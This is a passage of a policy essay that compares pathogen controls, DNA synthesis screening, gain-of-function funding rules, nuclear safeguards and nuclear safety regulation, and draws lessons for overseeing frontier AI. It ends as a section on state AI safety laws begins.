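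A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent must tell the program what it will hold, who will have access, what they will do and in which rooms. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which the laboratory must normally renew every three years. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. The laboratory also needs permission before sending a listed agent to anyone else.

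### What inspectors and incident reports have found

At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and had approved 8,902 people. That year the FBI identified 18 applicants whom the law bars from access, mostly because they had serious criminal convictions or were in the country illegally. Inspectors made 196 visits, and the program did not suspend or revoke any registrations.

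Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. One laboratory later found its missing agent, and the other eight losses were due to poor record-keeping. Laboratories also reported 273 releases, none of which caused illness. The term "release" includes needlestick injuries and spills as well as escapes from containment.

Only 83 of those releases happened at registered organisations. The other 190 happened at unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories testing a patient's sample without knowing what was in it. Releases at unregistered organisations accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release. The list can't prevent this kind of accident, because a laboratory can't register in advance for an organism it doesn't know it has.

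The program reports that since it began in 2003, work with listed agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no known illness among the public. That is a good record, though it is the program's own count. Serious accidents might also have been rare without the rules, so we can't tell from the record how many the program prevented.

### How a list goes wrong

The list has covered organisms that didn't need such strict control. In 2024, the three agents that laboratories most often registered with the CDC were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. The government removed all three in January 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*). People had argued in public comments that *Brucella* rarely kills, rarely spreads between people, and is treatable, according to North Carolina's health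 department (NCDHHS). The CDC had asked for those comments in 2020, so the correction took more than four years. APHIS (2024) expected the removal to "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics".

A list also leaves out any organism that officials haven't thought of, including one that somebody has just engineered. Officials can partly fix this by listing specific modifications, but they still have to foresee each one. For example, the list in force in 2024 didn't include the virus that causes COVID-19, which had already spread everywhere, but it did include certain laboratory-made hybrids of that virus and the older SARS virus.

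### What the list has cost researchers

The best-known evidence on the rules' burden on research comes from Dias and colleagues, whose results appear in the review *Pathogen Security*. They counted how many research papers scientists produced per million dollars of funding before and after 2002, when the stricter rules began. For comparison, they included *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list.

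| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (listed) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus (listed) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers about *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. After allowing for that, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, because funding for both subjects grew after the September 11 attacks and the study didn't consider whether scientists had moved to more expensive kinds of research. The rules may well have made research more expensive, but the number of papers published each year still rose.

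Withdrawals and slow approvals are other signs of a burden. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations gave up their registrations with the Federal Select Agent Program. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, but that doesn't show whether the rules influenced them. Joining can also be slow. In 2024 the program approved an application that had been waiting since 2019. Inspection reports are much quicker. In 2025 the program issued 164 final reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 working days.

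### Defining the dangerous experiment

A list of organisms is a poor guide when the danger comes from what scientists do to them. This became obvious when researchers created an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Scientists call such work "gain-of-function" research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Since the H5N1 work, the US government has repeatedly changed how it describes the experiments that worry it.

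| Policy | Organisms covered | What brings an experiment under the policy | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014 | 15 named agents | Any of seven kinds of result, such as making an agent more harmful | Review |
| Funding pause of 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Scientists could reasonably expect the virus to become more harmful, or to spread more easily between mammals through the air | No new federal money |
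| Policy of 2017 | Any pathogen | An enhanced pathogen would probably be both very contagious and very harmful to people | Review before funding |
| Policy of 2024 | A longer list, plus any pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Certain listed results, or an enhancement that could seriously threaten public health or national security | Review, at a higher level for the riskiest work |
| Policy of 2026 | Almost anything that can cause disease or damage | A "substantial risk" of any of seven kinds of result, if society could suffer serious harm | No federal money |

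The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* describes the 2014 dual-use policy, which required federally funded scientists to alert their institutions to possible misuse of their work. The policy covered only work that both involved a listed organism and fit a description of the danger, so a scientist working on an unlisted organism could ignore it.

Whether the 2014 pause covered an experiment depended on what scientists expected it to do. Reason (2025) recounts critics' complaint that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept funding gain-of-function research with SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH officials have maintained that this work did not meet the government's definition. Even if they were right, the work could still have been unsafe, because an experiment can unexpectedly make a virus more dangerous.

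The 2017 policy ended the pause and set up a review panel in the health department. Klotz and Koblentz, two biosecurity specialists, thought its principles were reasonable but its review process was too weak. The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and approved almost all of them. It depended on funding agencies to refer projects to it, and an agency that wants to fund a project has a reason to read the definition narrowly.

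### Whether the 2024 policy was good enough

The 2024 policy extended special reviews to more experiments but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for stricter control, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance, though he was disappointed that the government wouldn't give the public detailed information about risky research.

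The day before the policy was due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Experts worried that the order's vague wording could stop useful, fairly safe studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

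The government missed its deadline, and researchers disagreed about how much that mattered. David Gillum, a biosafety specialist, complained that agencies and scientists had no clear guidance. He had also studied how people who manage laboratory safety viewed the 2024 policy (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025, *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*). The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson replied on the website of Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter limits. He thought the 2024 policy was very detailed but never dealt properly with the most dangerous experiments. He also thought leaving virologists without guidance was less bad than letting those experiments continue.

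Wain-Hobson's argument is persuasive if the suspension stops mainly dangerous work. But about half of the 40 projects still suspended in 2026 concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

### The 2026 ban

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, finally came on July 20, 2026. It forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven results, if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The results include making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread and changing which species it can infect. The ban also covers mirror life.

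The seven results closely follow those in the 2012 policy, which required a review of research on 15 agents that could produce them. The new policy covers practically any harmful microbe or toxin and forbids funding such research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research.

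Scientists have to classify their own work. If a project could "potentially" lead to one of the seven results, it goes to a new independent panel. The panel should normally advise the funding agency within 90 days on whether the project falls under the ban, and the agency then decides. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work raises no concern. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

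This corrects a weakness of the 2017 policy, because funding agencies no longer decide alone what an outside panel sees. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, also says the government has replaced several "complex and subjective" policies with "a single, clear standard", but it is harder to accept that the standard is clear.

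Under the policy, a "substantial risk" of a forbidden result leads to a ban, while a "non-trivial likelihood" leads only to a review. The policy gives no number for either, so experts could reasonably disagree about which description fits an experiment they thought had a 10% chance of making a virus more contagious. Ordinary work can also be hard to classify. A scientist who adapts a human virus to infect mice to test a vaccine has changed which species it can infect. Whether the government may fund that work then depends on whether it could seriously harm society, and experts may disagree about that too.

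ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, calls the distinction between banned and reviewable research "ambiguous as written" and warns that the policy will weaken preparations for future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking bans on useful research.

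Some biosecurity researchers also have doubts about the policy. Even Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, said that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general.

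The penalties are likely to discourage legitimate research, whatever the intention. A scientist who reports a harmless project loses some time, but one who fails to report a dangerous project could lose five years of funding. Cautious scientists will therefore report too much or choose another subject. Clear examples from the funding agencies would help, and the policy gave the agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance.

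The policy has much less power over private research. Institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must report risky work they do with other money, but laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules. The government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop all such research.

### Checking orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check an order without regulating the customer's whole laboratory. In 2009, leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure, which they updated in 2017. Members compare each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, keep records, and report suspicious orders to the authorities, as described in The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic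 Acid Sequencing*.

The US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010 and revised it in 2023. President Biden's order on AI then led the White House science office (OSTP) to publish the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in 2024. It required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. This let the government use its funding to influence private companies without ordering them to screen.

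At first the framework mainly covered sequences from organisms and toxins that the government already regulated, so screening missed some of the same dangers as the list. From October 2026, it would have covered more sequences that help an organism cause disease or make a toxin poisonous, even if they came from an unlisted organism or toxin, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

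The executive order of May 2025 interrupted this plan by directing agencies to revise or replace the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) concludes that the order left the future of screening uncertain. In September 2026, the ASPR's page on the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still promised an update once a new version was ready.

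### Should screening be compulsory?

Voluntary screening is weak because buyers can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. Even if companies with 90% of the market checked every order perfectly, they wouldn't stop 90% of attacks, because a determined attacker would look for a company in the other 10%. A rule that covers only recipients of federal funding doesn't solve this, since attackers are unlikely to be among them.

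Supporters of compulsory screening therefore want Congress to act. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a 2023 bill, would have required companies to screen orders, but Congress didn't pass it. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), ARI asked for clearer legal authority over buyers without federal funding and welcomed the 2025 executive order's call for legislative proposals. In a June 2026 open letter, reported in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening and record-keeping.

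Even AEI, a think tank that usually prefers light regulation, has published support for mandatory gene synthesis screening. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a law would mostly require what responsible companies already do. Companies that screen now pay for checks that their rivals can skip. If everyone had to screen, those rivals would lose that advantage, and foreign suppliers that refused would lose access to the American market.

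An American law would still leave gaps. Suppliers could keep selling DNA without screening in countries that don't require it, and benchtop machines will let more laboratories make their own. The 2024 framework asked manufacturers to build screening into these machines, so that DNA made without an order would still be checked.

### A test with AI-designed proteins

AI has made screening harder by helping scientists design proteins not found in nature. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz published a test of this problem in *Science*. They used AI to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

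The programs recognised the original proteins well but missed many of the redesigned ones. Before publishing, the researchers shared this privately with the software's developers and with government officials, and developers improved their programs. Afterwards, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to still work. The researchers also restricted access to the details that could help someone misuse the findings.

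The results show that a screening program can fail on new designs when it relies on resemblance to known threats, but not how often a real attacker would succeed, because a variant that looks promising on a computer may not work in a laboratory. Developers fixed much of the screening problem with a software update before the weakness became public, whereas the government took more than four years to remove *Brucella* from its list.

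### The best value of the three designs

Compulsory DNA screening would probably give the most protection for the burden it imposes. It would apply to everyone who orders from a covered supplier, with or without federal funding, and most honest customers would notice little. By contrast, the 2026 policy requires every institution that receives federal life sciences money to set up a review committee with at least five expert members and train its researchers every year, even though many of those institutions will never do a dangerous experiment.

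The evidence on the cost of screening is only indirect. Leading companies have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, so they can evidently afford it, but a small company might find it harder. The evidence on what screening catches is better, because researchers can test the software against known threats and measure what it misses. It is much harder to test whether a list or a definition has prevented a disaster. But software tests cover only part of the screening system, because staff also have to investigate the warnings and judge whether a customer is honest.

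Screening mainly protects against people who have no sample of a dangerous pathogen. It does nothing about samples people already have, so the government still needs the Select Agent Program to control who can hold the most dangerous organisms. The program regulates only 230 organisations, so the national burden is fairly small, even if it is heavy for some of them.

Screening also wouldn't prevent an accident by a trusted scientist with a good reason to order the DNA. To prevent such accidents, the government needs to define dangerous experiments, but its definition could be much narrower than the one in the 2026 policy. A rule limited to experiments that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic would not cover most tuberculosis research. The independent panel and its audits would still be useful, because they would make it harder for scientists and funding agencies to decide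 for themselves that the rule doesn't apply.

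## What nuclear oversight achieved and what it cost

Governments have overseen nuclear technology since the 1940s, so it offers a much longer record than DNA screening or AI. They have used two very different methods. The oversight meant to stop weapons from spreading is modest. International inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses, but the peaceful work stays lawful. The oversight meant to prevent accidents goes further, because national regulators decide whether a company may build and run each power plant in the industry.

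### Keeping track of uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Most of them rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while every other member promised never to acquire any. In return, those members may use nuclear technology peacefully, as long as they accept IAEA "safeguards". These work in three steps:

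1. **Declaration.** The government lists its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and gives the agency the design of each plant.
2. **Accounting.** Each plant records everything that comes in and goes out, and regularly measures what it has.
3. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the records with what they find. They count and weigh items, take samples, and use cameras and seals to learn whether anyone has moved material between visits.

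Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If it measures only 518 kg, somebody may have taken 2 kg, or the measurements may be slightly off. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb.

Accounting works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well for powders and liquids. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Cameras and seals have to make up for this measurement error.

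In the early 2020s the IAEA spent about €150 million a year on safeguards worldwide, a small sum by the standards of the nuclear industry. That figure excludes what governments and plant operators spend to comply.

### Nine nuclear-armed countries

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, only nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. North Korea is the only country that joined as a non-nuclear state and then built a bomb. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining in 1991.

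Inspectors have not caught every violation. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and checked the material Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings there and elsewhere. The agency discovered the programme's scale only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which countries declare much more and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Inspectors did better in Iraq in 2003, when the UN Security Council had given them much wider powers. They reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search later confirmed that Iraq had not revived it.

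In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but nobody stopped its weapons program. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 after years of deals and disputes, and tested a bomb in 2006.

### What inspectors have lost in Iran

The IAEA estimated that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the agency considers enough for a bomb. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. The agency can no longer determine how much of the uranium remains or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

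On June 12, Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. In November 2026 they still didn't know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Over the previous three months, Iran had let them inspect only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

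Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, calling access "Iran's legal obligation". Iran replies that its enemies could use the inspectors' findings to choose new targets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. That argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, but inspections do depend on a country believing that openness is safer than secrecy. The 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running, and left the inspectors without a reliable account of the uranium.

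### How much credit does the treaty deserve?

Kennedy's warning can't show how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty. Many members never wanted them, so they gave up little by promising not to build any. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore exaggerate the treaty's effect.

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may be ones that didn't want weapons anyway, and political scientists have tried to allow for this. In 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty hadn't deterred proliferation worldwide. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used each country's record on other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments. After adjusting for that, they still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This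 is better evidence that the treaty itself helped, though a general willingness to sign treaties is an imperfect guide to whether a government wants a bomb.

American pressure and protection also helped the treaty limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, to give up their weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions has been more effective than it looks, because countries that fear sanctions don't start programmes. American protection also gave allies less need for a bomb of their own.

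The treaty probably helped, but nobody can say how much. Safeguards alone would have done much less, because inspectors can report a violation but can't punish it.

### The safety record of nuclear power

Edward Parson counts nuclear power among the well-managed risks, and supports this with the death tolls in *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

| Accident | Deaths soon afterwards | Projected deaths from radiation-induced cancer |
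|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | None | None |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | About 35 | About 4,000, among 5 million people with lower exposure |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | About 50, all from the evacuation | Close to none |

Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. Parson imagines replacing all those plants with Soviet reactors run by Soviet staff. Even with three accidents like Chernobyl every year, the country would lose fewer people than it lost to coal.

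Some estimates of the harm are much higher. In 2006, Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected that Chernobyl would cause about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. If they are right, even one Chernobyl a year would have killed more people than American coal did in 2010. Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, many among evacuees. Nuclear power still looks far safer than coal, because the world has had only one accident like Chernobyl.

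There is some evidence that oversight made nuclear power safer, though a good safety record alone doesn't prove it. About half the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment building, which American regulators required, kept in most of the radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor had no such building. Japan's reactors had containment, but their regulator was too close to the industry, and the sea wall at Fukushima was too low for the tsunami.

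Companies also policed each other. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. Trout (2024) recounts in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that when one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the government regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout credits the institute's success partly to peer pressure and partly to the constant threat of government action, so that success is weak evidence that an industry can regulate itself without the state.

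### Why American reactors became so expensive

Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but it has authorised only a fraction of that number since, according to the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Critics blame the regulators. The cost studies partly support this view but also identify other causes.

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, leaving out interest on loans. American reactors begun in 1967 cost about $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Those begun around 1972 cost $1,800 to $2,500. Reactors still unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost up to $11,000 per kilowatt.

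The earlier increase came before the accident, so the government's reaction to the accident can't explain it, although rules were already getting stricter. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell by about half. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear power doesn't inevitably become more expensive. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in 2017 that leaving interest out of the costs hides the expense of delays, and that nobody had independently checked the South Korean figures. South Korea is also an awkward model because investigators there later found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

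In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues used five decades of American data to study why nuclear plants had become more expensive to build. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that. At recent plants, worker productivity was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

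This evidence contradicts the claim that regulation explains the whole increase, but it doesn't show that regulation was unimportant. If a rule changes halfway through construction, engineers have to redesign the plant while supervisors wait, so regulation may have caused some of the soft costs.

### Safety without a stopping point

The rule that critics attack most often requires radiation exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. American regulators introduced it in 1971. It applies in addition to fixed yearly limits of 5,000 millirem for workers and 100 millirem for the public. (The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from all sources, including natural ones.) An operator already well below the limits must still reduce exposure if it reasonably can.

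The rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, calculates that an extra 100 millirem every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. An extra 1 millirem a year would add about 0.0035 percentage points. Under this model, every reduction brings some benefit, however tiny, so the only limit on how far an operator must reduce doses is what is "reasonably" achievable.

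Nuclear regulators require plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable." Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, thinks the word "reasonably" has failed to limit what they demand. He argues that regulators ask whether a plant can afford a reduction in exposure, not whether the reduction is worth its cost. If engineers found a cheaper way to build reactors, regulators could demand more protection until nuclear power cost as much as its competitors again. AI Impacts' *nuclear power* reports his estimate that nuclear electricity would cost $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour under better regulation, instead of $70 to $120.

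In July 2026 the NRC accepted part of this criticism and proposed dropping ALARA. It said people had often applied its standards "without a reasonable stopping point", and that this may have done more harm than the radiation by holding back nuclear power. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, agrees that "the 'reasonable' part got lost" (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

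The NRC publishes a dollar value for avoiding radiation, which in principle limits how much companies need to spend on reducing exposure. At about $5,200 per rem (1,000 millirem), a shield that spared each of ten workers 100 millirem would be worth up to $5,200. But the NRC admits that companies generally spend much more per rem than this. They may fear that an inspector will disagree about what is reasonable.

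However, ALARA is unlikely to be the main reason American reactors cost so much. Countries around the world have adopted the same principle, including ones where reactors cost far less. The NRC expects its proposal to save the industry only $9.53 million a year, or about $100,000 for each American power reactor if they received all of it. A new plant can cost more than $30 billion. Designers of new reactors might save more, and Devanney objects to the regulators' whole approach, but the official estimate gives little support to his claim that the effect is so large.

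### Deaths from the fuel burned instead

Excessive caution can also kill people if it keeps coal plants running. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. When Germany closed much of its nuclear industry after Fukushima, coal plants supplied a large part of the missing electricity. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. However, the closures were a ban, and most safety rules are less restrictive.

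By a rough calculation, if regulators delayed a large reactor by a year and coal plants filled the gap, about 57 people would die. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours of electricity a year. American coal plants produced about 1,850 terawatt-hours in 2010 and caused about seven deaths per terawatt-hour.

Whether the delay would be worthwhile depends on how dangerous the reactor is. The government-commissioned estimate was one case of serious core damage in 20,000 reactor-years, or a chance of about 0.2% over 40 years. At that rate, even if every such accident killed 4,000 people, the expected toll would be only eight deaths, so no safety improvement could justify the delay. The insurers' figure was one in 400 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected toll would be about 380 deaths, and the delay would save lives on balance if it removed more than 15% of the risk. Regulators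 in the 1970s couldn't be sure which figure was closer to the truth, so some of their caution was sensible.

The calculation exaggerates the danger from the reactor, since Three Mile Island shows that serious core damage needn't kill anyone. It also leaves out harm other than deaths, such as the Fukushima accident forcing about 150,000 people from their homes. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of that accident at 21.5 trillion yen, nearly $190 billion at the time. A new reactor today would often replace gas, wind or solar power, so delaying it would cause fewer deaths than a delay did when the alternative was coal.

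### Who pays after an accident

In the 1950s, insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a nuclear disaster, and companies wouldn't build reactors without coverage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much the industry can owe after an accident and requires operators to arrange money for claims in advance. After a serious accident, victims don't have to prove that the operator was careless, and the operator's coverage pays even if a supplier was at fault.

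The money to pay for a nuclear accident comes from two sources. Each large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused it. This brings the total to about $16 billion. At first the government promised to pay most of the bill, but in the 1970s Congress replaced that promise with the industry's shared pool.

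The pool gives companies a reason to care about each other's safety. A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. This helps explain why operators were willing to let their rivals inspect them.

But $16 billion would have covered less than a tenth of the cost of Fukushima. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a high cap with compulsory insurance is better than unlimited liability that the company couldn't meet. That is a good argument for this way of compensating victims, but the public would still bear most of the loss from the largest accidents, so the Act doesn't remove the need for safety rules.

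### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14300*, which gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to rewrite its regulations. The order also required the NRC to cut staff and to decide each application to build and run a new reactor within 18 months. The aim is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Several changes followed in the second half of 2026.

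| Date | Change | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Replace ALARA with set dose levels that trigger particular precautions | Proposed |
| July 1 | Revise the rules for licensing reactors, safety oversight and choosing sites | Proposed |
| October 22 | Let companies support their applications with data from government demonstration reactors | Final |
| October 30 | Settle most legal challenges to licences in about a year, and the simplest in about six months | Final |
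| November 12 | Focus the independent safety committee on new kinds of reactor and important safety questions | Final, awaiting publication |

The licensing proposal alone runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The order called the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk flawed, but the NRC kept the model because it found no accepted alternative.

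Under the radiation proposal, operators would no longer have to try to reduce public doses already below 25 millirem a year. Above that level, they could weigh the costs and benefits of reducing doses further. The annual limits of 100 millirem for the public and 5,000 millirem for workers would stay, but a worker could receive up to twice the limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below it. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh telling reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity".

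Doses could still rise, because operators now aim to keep exposure from a plant's wastewater to 3 millirem a year, but under the proposal they wouldn't have to act until it reached 25. On the NRC's model, 25 millirem a year would add about 0.09 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer. That risk is small for any one person, but the expected savings are small too. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist, warns in Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) that the savings could disappear if workers demanded higher pay for higher doses. His colleague Nicole Martinez supports set dose levels but suspects that some of the changes would just replace one kind of subjectivity with another.

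A clear stopping point is an improvement, whether or not 25 millirem is the right one. The plan for the safety committee is riskier. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports the agency's assurance that independent review will continue, but the committee will examine fewer questions just as the agency is cutting staff, working to new deadlines and rewriting many other rules. Nobody can yet tell how the changes will affect costs or accidents, because reactors take years to build and serious accidents are rare.

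The overhaul shows that a government can loosen strict rules, but that doing so can take a long time. ALARA had been in place for 44 years when critics petitioned the NRC to drop it in 2015. The agency took six years to refuse, and reversed its position only after a presidential order.

### What carries over to other technologies

Safeguards work because nuclear material is scarce and inspectors can weigh it. The same method could help them keep track of advanced AI chips, which they can count. It would work badly for viruses and finished AI models, because people can copy them. A single missing file could give everybody the model, while 8 kg of missing plutonium might mean one extra bomb.

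Countries accepted inspections partly because they received something in return, and because the United States pressured its allies. An agreement on AI or dangerous biology would need similar inducements. Trade in chips or shared research might provide some, but a country that expects AI to determine its military future may want more.

The industry's shared insurance pool would be easier to copy. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and if each had to pay towards a disaster caused by any of them, they would have good reason to inspect one another. Kierans and colleagues think nuclear power is the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they studied, because an accident in either could do more damage than the industry could pay for. But nuclear engineers know what a meltdown is and learned a lot from Three Mile Island, which killed nobody. AI developers disagree about what their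 worst accident would look like, and they may not get such a harmless warning.

Any rule that requires "reasonable" safety needs a published threshold for when a company has done enough. Regulators also need to count the harm from delay.

The price of American reactors is a poor guide to the cost of modest oversight, though opponents of new rules often cite it. American reactors are built under a system that requires permission for every plant. Inspection costs far less, and one $30 billion power station costs as much as about 200 years of IAEA safeguards for the whole world. Supporters have to be equally careful in citing the safety record of American reactors, because it was also achieved under strict licensing. Nobody knows whether the reactor at Three Mile Island would have had a containment building if the rules had required only reporting and inspection.

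## What light oversight of AI has done so far

Laws on advanced AI have a much shorter record than nuclear inspections. California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, and the European Union regulates general-purpose models under its AI Act. All four mostly require companies to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. None requires a company to get government permission before it trains or releases a model.

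### What companies have to do

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes as they stood in June 2026. Under all nine, a developer should write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of its models and take steps to reduce them. They differ more on who checks the plan and how quickly a developer must report an accident.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
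|---|---|---|---|---|
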